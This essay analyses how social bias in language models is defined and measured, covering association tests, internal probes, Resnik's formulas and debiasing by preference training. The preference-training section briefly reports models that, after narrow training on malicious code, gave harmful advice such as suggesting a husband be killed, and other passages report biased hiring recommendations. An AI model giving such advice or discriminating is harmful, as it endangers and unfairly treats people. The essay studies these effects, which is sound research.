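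The remaining doubts about whether the models react to race, class or spelling weaken the claim that they infer a speaker's race and then judge the speaker by it. These doubts weaken the claim that speakers of the dialect get worse decisions much less, since a rejected applicant loses the job whichever feature the model reacted to. Resnik cites the dialect results in arguing that harmful bias is unavoidable in such models.

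### Association tests for chat models

Many companies don't let researchers see their models' word probabilities or vectors. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces two tests that need only the model's answers. These tests name groups or use typical first names, but they never ask for an opinion about a group. GPT-4 did well on tests that come closer to asking for one. For example, when questions about people from different groups lacked the information needed for an answer, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

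Their word association test adapts the IAT, as WEAT did for word vectors. A prompt might list seven words about weddings and seven about offices, in random order, and tell the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. In the worked example in the preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, so the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. However, the preprint's printed formula divides by the number of words each name received. Julia has three wedding words out of four and Ben has six office words out of ten, so that formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1, or 0.35.

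Like StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the test counts a model's choices but does not measure how strong each preference is. A model that always picked the more probable pronoun would score 1 even if its probability of "she" were 0.51 for nurses and 0.49 for doctors.

In the relative decision test, the model chooses between two people. In response to one prompt, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black job candidate and a white one, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. The score is the share of decisions that disadvantage the marginalised group, so 0.5 means no bias.

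Bai and colleagues gave both tests to eight chat models from 2023 and 2024, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In each test, the models as a group showed a significant bias for 19 of the 21. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names in the word test, and Buddhism and body weight in the decision test. Both tests found a preference for gay people, so not every bias was against the marginalised group. The models refused about a fifth of the decisions but none of the word lists.

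Race produced the strongest word associations. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. But "black" and "white" are also colours with long-standing figurative meanings, and the bias was smaller when the prompts used African names. Some of the effect may therefore come from words such as "blackmail" rather than from associations with people.

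The preprint also reports that GPT-4's word score predicted its decisions, with the odds of a discriminatory decision about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so it had its word list in front of it when it made the decision. Having just written "Julia" after "wedding", it may have continued the pattern. Decisions about one person at a time were less biased. For instance, GPT-4 recommended science to female students 91 per cent of the time and the humanities 100 per cent.

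Bai and colleagues do not treat a score of zero as the ideal, because a model without these associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. They recommend using the word test to find areas to investigate.

### Reasoning and interference

Newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* repeated the word test for 15 of the stereotypes, with and without such reasoning. These are the average scores:

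| model | without reasoning | with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The changes for Gemini and Llama were not significant. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Claude is the clearest case because the researchers changed only a setting. They found no similar reduction for neutral words such as "cause", which mostly appear in negative contexts. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. It may instead give the model's training against social stereotypes more chance to affect the answer.

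Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, used a task that has correct answers. The model sees a word such as "office" and chooses between two labels. In the congruent version these are "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and in the incongruent version the genders trade places. The correct label is always the one with "Career". Interference is the loss of accuracy when the labels go against the stereotype:

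ΔP = P(correct | congruent) − P(correct | incongruent)

Cohen and Kincaid tested three models, each with 160 trials on career and family and 160 on science and arts. They estimated the rate of valid answers separately, so that refusals would not count as mistakes. The rate was above 98 per cent for every model.

| model | career and family, ΔP | 95 per cent interval | science and arts, ΔP | 95 per cent interval |
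|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 | 0.026 to 0.173 | 0.020 | 0.003 to 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.049 | 0.002 | −0.002 to 0.011 |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 | −0.003 to 0.017 | 0.001 | −0.003 to 0.007 |

With 80 trials in each version, Claude's 0.086 amounts to about seven extra mistakes, and Gemini's 0.017 to one or two. Cohen and Kincaid interpret GPT-5's null result as a lack of detectable interference, not as proof of neutrality. The task is easy, and interference is hard to detect in a model that almost never makes a mistake. A model could also label "office" correctly every time and still assign it to Ben in the word association test, where neither name is wrong.

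### Associations inside the model

A model might also treat groups differently in its internal calculations without showing it in its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They took the numbers that a model computes while reading sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", averaged them, and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. The result is a direction e, much like the gender direction in word vectors. For a new text with internal vector h, the expertise score is

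E = h · e / ‖e‖

To test whether the direction e affects behaviour, they added it to the models' internal numbers or subtracted it. Adding it made the models' answers to work-related questions more complex. In a hiring task with 111 résumés, Gemma-2-2B accepted 49.6 per cent of candidates with no intervention, 74.6 per cent with e added and 24.8 per cent with e subtracted.

Fuentes and Mueller then appended phrases such as "I'm a woman" to the questions and compared the scores. They report that E varied with gender, race and income, while the complexity of the answers varied mainly with income. The differences did not always follow stereotypes. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to users who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or low-income. The evidence for race and gender is unclear because a caption to the main results says these groups did not differ significantly,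 contrary to the abstract.

In the hiring task, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller take this to mean that tests of behaviour underestimate bias. The internal differences may instead have been too small to affect the decisions. Adding e changes hiring, but this is a large, deliberate intervention and doesn't show that the much smaller differences between groups have the same effect. For Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score is a doubtful measure of how that model judges applicants.

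In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) compared internal and visible bias more directly. They inserted 470 first names into the same biographies and asked four models for the person's job. Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more often when they had feminine names and pastors more often when they had masculine ones. For each of 28 jobs, the researchers also measured how closely the job's probability followed the femininity of the name inside the model. Across jobs, this measure had a rank correlation with visible bias of 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. An internal measure can suggest where to look for biased behaviour, but it can't replace testing the behaviour, because this one missed some biased jobs, including nurse, and wrongly flagged others, including physician.

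### Specifying the inputs, outputs and stage

A definition that covers these cases can keep the form of a gap between two distributions:

bias = d( Pₘ(y | x), Pₘ(y | x′) )

The texts x and x′ no longer need to contain protected terms. They can differ in dialect, a first name or a hobby, but anyone using the definition has to list the differences that should not matter. Paired tweets can differ only in wording, while unrelated tweets can also differ in topic. The user also has to specify the outputs y, because GPT-4's adjectives for Black people were favourable but its choices between candidates were not.

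The subscript m stands for the model at a particular stage of training and with particular settings. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on human feedback on its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert stereotypes did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The gap between overt and covert therefore widened because the overt stereotypes improved. The paper's discussion also describes models with this training as having stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison found no significant increase. The two models are commercial and may also differ in other ways.

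In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models sentence openings that name no group, such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training on instructions or preferences did so.

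## Bias as reliance on prior expectations

Measures that compare social groups count a model as biased if its output changes with the group. Resnik starts with a different fault, deciding in advance and paying too little attention to the case at hand. The resulting formula assigns infinite bias to a model that ignores gender. A second formula is meant to identify harmful bias, which Resnik argues current kinds of language models cannot avoid.

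### Prior and posterior

The first version of the paper, which Resnik posted in June 2024, contained the argument but no definition of bias. The version published in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2025 adds one, although Resnik doubts that a single agreed definition exists. It starts from the American Psychological Association's dictionary, which describes bias as "an inclination or predisposition for or against something". A predisposition exists before any particular case comes up. Resnik therefore compares a system's outputs given an input a, the posterior distribution P(o | a), with its outputs when the input is ignored, the prior distribution P(o):

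B = 1 / KL( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

The KL divergence measures how much the input changes the output, and a smaller change means higher bias. In the toy corpus, the input is the pronoun, the output is the job, and the prior is the overall share of each job.

| | nurse | doctor | teacher | KL divergence from the prior | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prior | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | | |
| after "she" | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.079 | 12.6 |
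| after "he" | 0.017 | 0.483 | 0.5 | 0.062 | 16.2 |

A model that always predicts the overall shares has a divergence of zero, so its bias is infinite under this definition, but it has no bias under the two-group definition.

The average divergence, weighted by how common each pronoun is, is 0.069. This is exactly how much using the pronoun lowers the average loss on the job word (from 0.9433 to 0.8746). Training on this text therefore reduces bias in Resnik's first sense, and in doing so creates the gap between "she" and "he".

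### Why both can be called bias

A judge who convicts every defendant treats men and women alike, so this judge is unbiased under the two-group definition. Resnik's formula gives infinite bias, because no evidence could change the verdict. A judge who convicts every man and acquits every woman produces the largest possible gap between the groups. If half the defendants are men, Resnik's score for this judge is only 1.4, because the verdict depends heavily on the input. Most people would call both judges biased, the first for deciding in advance and the second for deciding on the wrong grounds.

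The toy model's only input is the pronoun, so ignoring the pronoun means ignoring everything known about the person. With more information, the two faults can coincide. In a comment on *Stochastic parrots extended*, a 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, a reader recalls a foster daughter whose expectation about women outweighed what she was plainly told about an aunt. When she learned that the aunt had finished medical school and become a physician, she asked, "Nurse?"

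The formula does not include how much an input ought to matter. A weather forecaster who ignores horoscopes is infinitely biased with respect to horoscopes. The same problem appears in the toy corpus if the model guesses the pronoun from the job, with a prior of 0.4 for "she" and 0.6 for "he":

| | nurse | doctor | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the prior | 0.551 | 0.034 | 0 |
| B | 1.8 | 29.3 | infinite |

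By this measure, "nurse" has the least bias, although it has the most when bias is measured against equal shares or by the ratio between the pronouns. "Teacher" has infinite bias because its pronoun shares match the overall shares. The model reproduces its text perfectly in all three cases, so the scores only describe how much each job reveals about gender in that text.

A real model's prior is also hard to determine, because a prediction always follows some prompt. Kurita and colleagues had the same difficulty with the template "___ is a ___". One could average the model's predictions over many inputs, but the result would depend on the mix of inputs. If the toy model's prior gave the two pronouns equal weight, B would be 19.4 for "she" and 11.9 for "he", which reverses their order.

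Resnik does not regard this first kind of bias as a fault in itself, since learning is impossible without some predisposition. An account of bias still has to explain when a bias is harmful.

### The formula for harmful bias

Resnik describes harmful bias as the extent to which an output arises from information that the system should not have used. Let r_f(a) be the system's internal representation of the input, and let r_n(a) be the same representation without the forbidden information, such as a person's membership of a protected group. The printed formula is

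B_h = 1 / KL( P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)) )

If a model does not use the forbidden information, removing that information changes nothing, so the divergence is zero and the harmful bias is infinite. A model that relies heavily on the forbidden information gets a low score. This is the opposite of what the description calls for. The inverse appears in both the preprint that Resnik released after the paper's acceptance and the published article, so typesetting did not introduce it.

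The divergence without the inverse fits the stated intention. If the pronoun is forbidden in the toy model, removing it leaves only the overall share of each job. The corrected score is then 0.079 after "she", 0.062 after "he" and zero for a model that ignores gender. For the same three cases, the printed formula gives 12.6, 16.2 and infinity, which are also the values of B. A model that ignores the pronoun would therefore count as harmfully biased, although the harm is supposed to lie in using the pronoun.

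One of Resnik's remarks is hard to reconcile even with the first formula. Resnik expects every useful function to be biased, reasoning that a function that depended little on its inputs would be no good. But under the first formula, depending more on the inputs lowers the bias.

The corrected formula is related to the two-group gap, but it compares the output for each group with the output when the group is unknown, rather than with the output for the other group. Its average over the toy corpus, 0.069, is a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence between the jobs after "she" and the jobs after "he". An advantage of the formula is that what counts as forbidden can depend on the task. A pronoun might be forbidden for predicting someone's job but acceptable for choosing between "herself" and "himself".

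Someone still has to decide what to remove. In the version of the corpus where knitting usually goes with "she", removing both the pronoun and the knitting for a "she" who knits gives a score of 0.079. Removing only the pronoun gives 0.014, because knitting is still evidence that the person is a woman, so the prediction changes less. The model's output is the same in both calculations, but the score differs almost sixfold depending on whether knitting is treated as a fact about the person or as a substitute for gender.

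### Three statements about nurses

The argument that harmful bias is inevitable relies on three statements that Resnik considers statistically true in the United States today, and it does not require either formula.

| statement | why it is true | may one rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| nurses are healthcare workers | the meaning of the word | yes |
| nurses often wear blue at work | present circumstances | yes |
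| nurses often wear dresses to formal occasions | present circumstances | in many contexts, no |

In Resnik's example of misusing the third statement, a party guest sees a woman in a dress and a man in a suit and assumes the woman is more likely to be a nurse.

Resnik's argument starts from the fact that training rewards a model for predicting text accurately. The text reflects its writers' stereotypes along with their grammar and their knowledge of the world, and a model that predicts it well will learn much of the structure behind it. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" because of what the word means, and near "she" because of how society is arranged, but learning either pattern lowers the model's loss in the same way. Resnik concludes that the model has no basis for distinguishing what a word means from how society is arranged, or acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones. It will therefore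 learn harmful biases along with everything else, and later corrections cannot reliably isolate them.

Readers of Language Log argued mostly about the party. One objected that if most nurses are women, it can't be wrong to think that a woman is *more likely* to be one. Resnik replied that nobody should conclude from statistics what *is* true of an individual, but conceded that what is likely is "a subtler point". Resnik then gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant belongs to a group with a higher default rate. Even if the rate is accurate, Resnik suggested, the bank is wrong to treat group membership as the only property that matters.

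That describes a real fault, which B was designed to measure. The bank uses an expectation about the group in place of evidence about the person. But the description doesn't cover every case. Many people would object to a bank using race even if it also considered income, savings and debts, and disregarded nothing. The description also doesn't fit the party guest, who may know nothing about the woman except how she is dressed. In these cases, the wrong is using a particular kind of information, regardless of what else is considered. The published article keeps the party example almost unchanged.

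### What models can learn from text

The claim that models have "no basis for distinguishing" these statements is true if it refers to the training loss, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It doesn't follow that the trained model contains no information that separates them, because a model can learn distinctions that nobody labelled, such as the one between nouns and verbs. In a short comment on the paper, the Canadian writer Stephen Downes also doubts that models lack this ability, writing, "That's not so clear to me."

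"Waitress" refers to a woman by definition, while "nurse" only tends to, because most nurses are women. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, used a list of occupations scored for how male each word is by definition and by stereotype. They gave Llama models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and estimated how each score affected the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. They then edited the model's last layer to remove the stereotype while preserving the factual information about gender. The table shows how much a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he". A value of 1 means no effect.

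| model | stereotype, before | after | definition, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 13.43 |

The edit removed, and even slightly reversed, the stereotype's effect but left the definition's effect large, so the models must have represented the two at least partly separately. The difference in strength before the edit is weaker evidence of this, because "waitress" appears with "she" more consistently than "nurse" does, and simple word counts would show that too.

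Stereotypes and factual gender are hard to separate fully in a model. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) found that Llama 2 13B stored factual gender mainly in a few strong dimensions of its internal representation, and stereotypes in many weak ones. Erasing about 99 per cent of the covariance with stereotypes from the edited layers also removed between 54 and 69 per cent of the covariance with factual gender. In the model's predictions, the effect of stereotypes fell by about half and the effect of factual gender by about a third.

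Both studies needed people to say which words were stereotyped and which were gendered by definition. The models had learned much of this distinction, but nothing in them specified which associations to use and which to disregard. These results are still consistent with a weaker version of Resnik's claim, that predicting text can teach a model to distinguish two regularities but does not train it to stop using either.

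Neither study tested the line between acceptable and unacceptable inferences, which separates blue uniforms from dresses. Text does contain some evidence about this line, because people write about what they find offensive or unfair. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied a neighbouring case, toxic language. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a cleaned collection of web text, to which they added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. With more 4chan text, simple classifiers could more accurately tell from the models' internal numbers whether people had judged a passage toxic. The extra text also changed how toxic the models' own writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100:

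| 4chan share of the training text | before post-training | after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41.40 | 38.86 |
| 10 per cent | 49.50 | 27.45 |

The model trained on more toxic text was more toxic at first but much less toxic after preference training. A model that couldn't tell toxic text from other text should not have benefited from seeing more of it. However, an unfair inference is harder to recognise than toxicity because it can be made without offensive words, as in "She must be the nurse".

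Other research suggests that models pick up ideals as well as averages, but the evidence is shaky. In *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind for things such as hours of television a day. For 24 of 36 topics, the spontaneous number was on the ideal side of the average. But 32 of the 36 spontaneous numbers were between 2 and 6, including 3.7 calories a day and 3.2 hours of sleep a night. Since the ideal was usually lower than the average, a habit of answering with a small number would produce much the same result. The later version of the study, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), reports the shift towards an ideal across many domains and warns that it could distort decisions. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so its ideals may not have come from predicting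 text.

### Preference training as a cure

Of the remedies, Resnik mainly criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this form of preference training, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Resnik objects that the raters and the developers who choose and instruct them are also biased, so the method replaces the poorly understood biases of a vast number of writers with those of a much smaller group. Resnik adds that norms change, sometimes faster than companies release models, and gives examples such as the old stigma against wearing glasses and the sudden change in attitudes to handshakes during the COVID-19 pandemic.

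These are good reasons not to expect a permanent or neutral solution. But they don't show that the result will be as harmful as the original, because a small group's judgement can be better or worse than the average of the web.

A more technical objection concerns what the training optimises. Rewarding high ratings alone can produce gibberish that happens to score well, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

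average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The larger β is, the more closely the new model must resemble the old one. Resnik sees a conflict because the penalty that preserves the model's useful knowledge also preserves its biases.

The toy model shows how strong this protection is. Given "nurse", it predicts "she" with a probability of 0.9 and "he" with 0.1. Suppose the raters want more male nurses, so each "he" receives a reward of 1 and each "she" receives 0. The best distribution under the formula multiplies the original odds of "he" by e^(1/β). The probability of "she" falls to 0.77 with β = 1 and to 0.5 with β = 0.455, and a smaller β lowers it further. The penalty therefore limits change but does not rule it out. Real preference training can change a model's output a great deal, as the sharp rise in female characters in OLMo's writing suggests.

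Knowing what else has changed is harder. Resnik compares reducing bias to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else, and cites the finding that feedback training improved models' statements about Black people but not the models' associations with African American English. In a second example, researchers trained models to write malicious code, and the models then began giving harmful advice on unrelated matters, such as suggesting that a dissatisfied wife have her husband killed.

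That experiment is good evidence that narrow training can have unexpected effects. It also counts against another part of Resnik's argument. Resnik interprets it as a message to "be harmful" spreading from code to other subjects, and such a message could spread only if the model already represented harmful code and harmful advice as having something in common. (The common element might have come from earlier post-training instead of from text prediction.)

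Li and colleagues lend some support to Resnik's pessimism. They cite earlier research which found that preference training bypasses the internal mechanisms behind toxic text but doesn't remove them, so the mechanisms are easy to reactivate. Bypassing them can still be useful, but developers who rely on this need to keep testing that it works.

### Objections and replies

The published article ends with objections from reviewers and colleagues, one of which is that Resnik offers no proof. Resnik accepts this and contrasts the argument with another researcher's formal proof that language models must hallucinate under certain assumptions. Resnik holds that anyone who thinks models do learn the relevant distinctions should produce a counter-argument or evidence other than the model's own answers, because a model can give unbiased answers and still have biased associations. The two gender-editing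 studies provide such evidence, since they examined and changed the models' internal representations. They refute the claim that models cannot separate meaning from circumstance at all, but not the claim that harmful biases will survive.

Another objection is that nobody has shown much harm outside the laboratory. Resnik looked for systematic studies of real-world harm from biased language models and had trouble finding any. The reply is that signs of danger in laboratory tests are enough to delay a new drug, and that language models deserve similar caution. This argument is about how to act under uncertainty and doesn't show how often biased probabilities cause harm.

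Some critics point out that people are biased too. Resnik answers that we don't excuse a colleague's racism because the colleague is productive, and that a model's makers can simply change its design, which no one can do with human society. Resnik adds that people have long experience of human prejudice and ways of guarding against it, whereas the biases of models are unfamiliar and hard to foresee. The first two points are convincing, but the last is less so, because models are in one respect easier to check than people, as Cook and Kazinnik's experiment with loan applications showed. Someone deciding whether to use a model also needs to know whether it would be more or less biased than the person it replaces, and they can't learn that from an argument that all models are biased.

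Resnik also grants that the argument depends on assumptions about how developers build models. It applies to general-purpose models that learn only from a huge, unselective sample of human text, and the conclusion might change if these conditions do. Adding pictures would not be enough by itself, since photographs can contain the same skews. Selecting the text more carefully is more promising, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that removing bad text can make a model harder to correct.

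Resnik suggests building models that keep the stable meaning of a word separate from what it conveys in context. The stable meaning of "nurse" does not include gender, so such a model could treat the word's link with "she" as a separate kind of information. This would separate the first of the three statements about nurses from the other two, but it would not separate those two from each other, because neither blue uniforms nor dresses are part of the word's meaning. For that, Resnik envisions people writing rules about which information a model may use for which purpose. Such rules would be easier to inspect than thousands of ratings, but they would still depend on the judgement of whoever wrote them.

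Mukhopadhyay and colleagues later cite Resnik's conclusion and accept that, "if this is indeed the case", the field needs to reconsider how it designs these systems, but they still propose a method for reducing bias in existing models. Their proposal is compatible with Resnik's conclusion if "inevitable" means that some harmful bias will always remain. It would conflict with the stronger claim that no repair can make a worthwhile difference, but the evidence doesn't support that claim.

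## Bias as unfair prejudice

Resnik's account of harmful bias requires someone to decide which information a system should not use. That decision draws on the social sense of "bias" as unfair prejudice. Psychologists and sociologists defined prejudice decades before anyone measured it in a language model. Their definitions refer to feelings, status and history, which a table of word probabilities does not contain.

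### Prejudice as a feeling and as a position

In 1954, the psychologist Gordon Allport defined prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". Sibley and Barlow (2016) note that many textbooks have defined it the same way.

Parts of this definition have counterparts in a language model. A researcher can test whether a generalisation is faulty by comparing the model's probabilities with workforce statistics. Inflexibility means keeping an expectation about a person whatever the evidence, and Resnik's first formula measures something close to that. But a probability is not an antipathy, and the toy model's probability of only 0.1 for "he" for nurses doesn't mean that it dislikes male nurses. A model can still reproduce the words of writers who felt antipathy, and those words can hurt a reader whether or not the model has feelings.

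The sociologist Herbert Blumer thought that psychologists paid too much attention to feelings. In a 1958 essay, he argued that racial prejudice is basically a sense of group position, meaning a view of where one's own group should stand in relation to another. *Prejudice as Group Position* (Bobo, 1999) sets out the four features that Blumer found in the outlook of dominant groups. Their members feel superior, see the other group as fundamentally different, believe they have first claim to certain jobs, rights and resources, and fear that the other group wants a larger share. Blumer held that the first two features can produce dislike but become prejudice only when combined with the other two.

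A gap in word probabilities reflects this theory's claim that prejudice always involves a comparison between groups, but it doesn't show which group ranks higher. Swapping "she" and "he" in the toy corpus leaves the absolute difference for "nurse" at 0.208.

Blumer's theory also explains how prejudice can shape the decisions of people who feel none. He argued that a factory in a racially divided society might make more money by respecting the division, for example if workers or customers insisted on it. Many economists and sociologists had expected industry to wear down racial divisions, because a factory that hires the best workers makes more money. Blumer concluded that racial orders change mainly under political pressure. A company that trains a model to predict existing text, or to please the people who rate its answers, has a similar incentive to reproduce existing attitudes.

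Bobo considers the two theories more compatible than Blumer did, since Allport also included history and culture among the causes of prejudice. Bobo adds that the idea of group position can also apply to how subordinate groups see dominant ones and how minorities see each other.

### Unfair systems and the harm they do

In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum defined bias in computer systems without referring to attitudes. They called a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. By their definition, discrimination is unfair if it denies people something good, or gives them something bad, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A systematic error that treats nobody unfairly isn't bias, and neither is a single unfair decision that fits no pattern. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, a literature review by Ghosh and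 Wilson, credits Friedman and Nissenbaum with the first explicit treatment of bias in computer systems.

Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished three sources of bias, none of which requires anyone involved to be prejudiced. Suppose a hospital uses the toy model to choose pronouns in letters about staff. Preexisting bias comes from society, for example from the writers' habit of mentioning few women doctors. Technical bias comes from the design, for example from greedy decoding, which would make every doctor "he". Emergent bias appears only in use, for instance if a hospital where most doctors are women later adopts the same program.

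*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries". This definition is narrower than Friedman and Nissenbaum's in one respect, because it requires a historical cause. If a program systematically rejected job applicants for belonging to a group that has never lacked power, Friedman and Nissenbaum could call the program biased. Under the definition by Gallegos and colleagues, someone would also have to trace the rejections to a historical imbalance of power. This condition explains why many people regard some gaps as more serious than others of the same size, but it is a poor test of whether an individual has grounds for complaint.

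Researchers commonly divide the resulting harms into two kinds. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs, loans or housing. Ghosh and Wilson give the example of a Los Angeles County system for assessing homeless people, which systematically rated white adults as more vulnerable than Black or Latino adults, and so in greater need of permanent housing. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, or from its failure to recognise that the group exists.

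Gallegos and colleagues list seven forms of representational harm. A comparison of word probabilities between groups would detect some of them more easily than others:

| form of harm | example | would a gap between groups show it? |
|---|---|---|
| stereotyping | linking "Muslim" with "terrorist" | yes, if the test includes both words |
| misrepresentation | answering "I'm an autistic dad" with "I'm sorry to hear that" | yes, if the test compares it with other kinds of dad |
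| unequal performance | failing to recognise "he woke af" as English | only as a gap in error rates |
| insults and toxic language | slurs and threats | not if the model insults every group equally |
| exclusionary norms | writing "both genders" | no, because the phrase has no group term to swap |
| erasure | leaving out a group's language or experiences | only if the researcher thinks to include the group |

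(The fourth row combines two of their categories.) Even where a gap shows the harm, its size doesn't measure how bad the harm is. A slightly higher probability of "terrorist" may matter more than a much higher probability of "accountant".

### Departure from a norm

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) argues that all biased things, from coins to judges, systematically depart from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the standard set by a fair coin, and a biased referee departs from the norm of impartiality. Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word from a neutral one, because calling the referee biased is a criticism and calling the coin biased is not.

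Kelly's account has the same structure as a distance from a reference distribution, with the norm in place of the reference. The main difference is that Kelly requires a genuine norm for the pejorative sense of bias, while the distance can be computed from any reference, including one that nobody has reason to follow.

A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that the account covers too much. Someone who always makes the same mistake in long division departs systematically from a standard without being biased. The same is true of a referee who misunderstands one rule of basketball and applies it wrongly to both teams. Kelly replies that a useful theoretical definition may differ at the margins from ordinary usage. The reviewer doesn't accept this, because the account would also count common errors in logic as bias, and those are hardly marginal cases.

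The review also objects to how Kelly treats misleading evidence. People once had good grounds for believing that the sun goes around the earth. According to the reviewer, Kelly counts such beliefs as biased because they systematically miss the truth, whereas the right norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence. The toy model fits its evidence perfectly but may misrepresent the workforce. If it does, it is biased by the norm of truth but not by the norm of fitting the evidence. Unlike ancient astronomers, though, a developer chooses the evidence, and one who knows that the training text is skewed can't blame misleading evidence for what the model learns from it.

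Kelly thinks many biases involve failing to treat like cases alike. But someone can treat like cases alike and still treat them all badly. The review cites a player for the American football coach Vince Lombardi, who said that Lombardi treated everyone the same, "just like dogs". Lombardi's treatment of his players would show no gap between groups, and neither would the verdicts of the judge who convicts every defendant.

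Philosophers also disagree about whether the neutral sense exists. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that it doesn't and disputes both arguments in which Kelly relies on it. A practical version of this problem arises in language model research when a paper defines bias neutrally, as any difference between two distributions, and then treats every reduction in it as an improvement. Calling a reduction an improvement requires a reason beyond the neutral definition.

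### A skew without prejudice

Suppose a model gives "pregnant" a probability of 0.01 after "She is" and 0.0001 after "He is". The word is 100 times as likely after "she", a much larger ratio than the 13.5 for "nurse" in the toy corpus. Yet the model isn't being unfair to anyone by expecting pregnant people to be women in most cases. Equalising the two probabilities would only make it worse at predicting ordinary sentences. (Reducing the probability after "he" to zero would also be a mistake, because some transgender men become pregnant.)

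The same association can still lead to unfair treatment. A program that gave young women lower scores for a job because they might become pregnant would rely on an accurate statistic, but most people would call it discriminatory. Whether the skew does harm depends on what the program uses it for.

Ghosh and Wilson make a similar point about age. A program that offers flu vaccines to older adults before younger ones, and to children before adolescents, treats age groups differently because their risks differ. Ignoring age would be unfair to the people most likely to become seriously ill. They therefore want researchers to distinguish "bias", a slant that may be good or bad, from "harm". This distinction avoids calling the vaccine program unfair, but it gives "bias" a meaning that most readers won't expect. A researcher who adopts it has to explain each time why a particular bias does harm.

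### Harm without a skew

Treating groups alike can also be a mistake. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a clothing store that forbids staff to wear head coverings. Under US law, the store may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it generally has to accommodate a hijab. A model that gave the same answer for both would show no gap between groups, but its advice could lead the store to reject a Muslim applicant.

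Wang and colleagues (not the team that measured deviation bias) built eight tests around cases like this. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts about religion, employment, discrimination law or asylum, and four are normative, with answers that depend on values. In one normative test, the model has to judge whether it would be more harmful to assume that the man with a new briefcase or the man in a wheelchair failed to understand a discussion. The expected answer is the man in the wheelchair, because that assumption matches a stereotype about disabled people.

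Each test has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. Let A be the number of questions of the first kind for which the model picks the right group, and let W be the number of the second kind for which it wrongly picks either group. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

The first score falls when a model fails to pick a group where there is a real difference, and the second falls when it picks one where there is no difference. Guessing at random among the three options scores one third on both. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A model that rarely picked a group, with an A of 200 and a W of 10, would score 0.2 and 0.95.

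Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models tended to have better contextual awareness than weaker models, but their difference awareness was no better.

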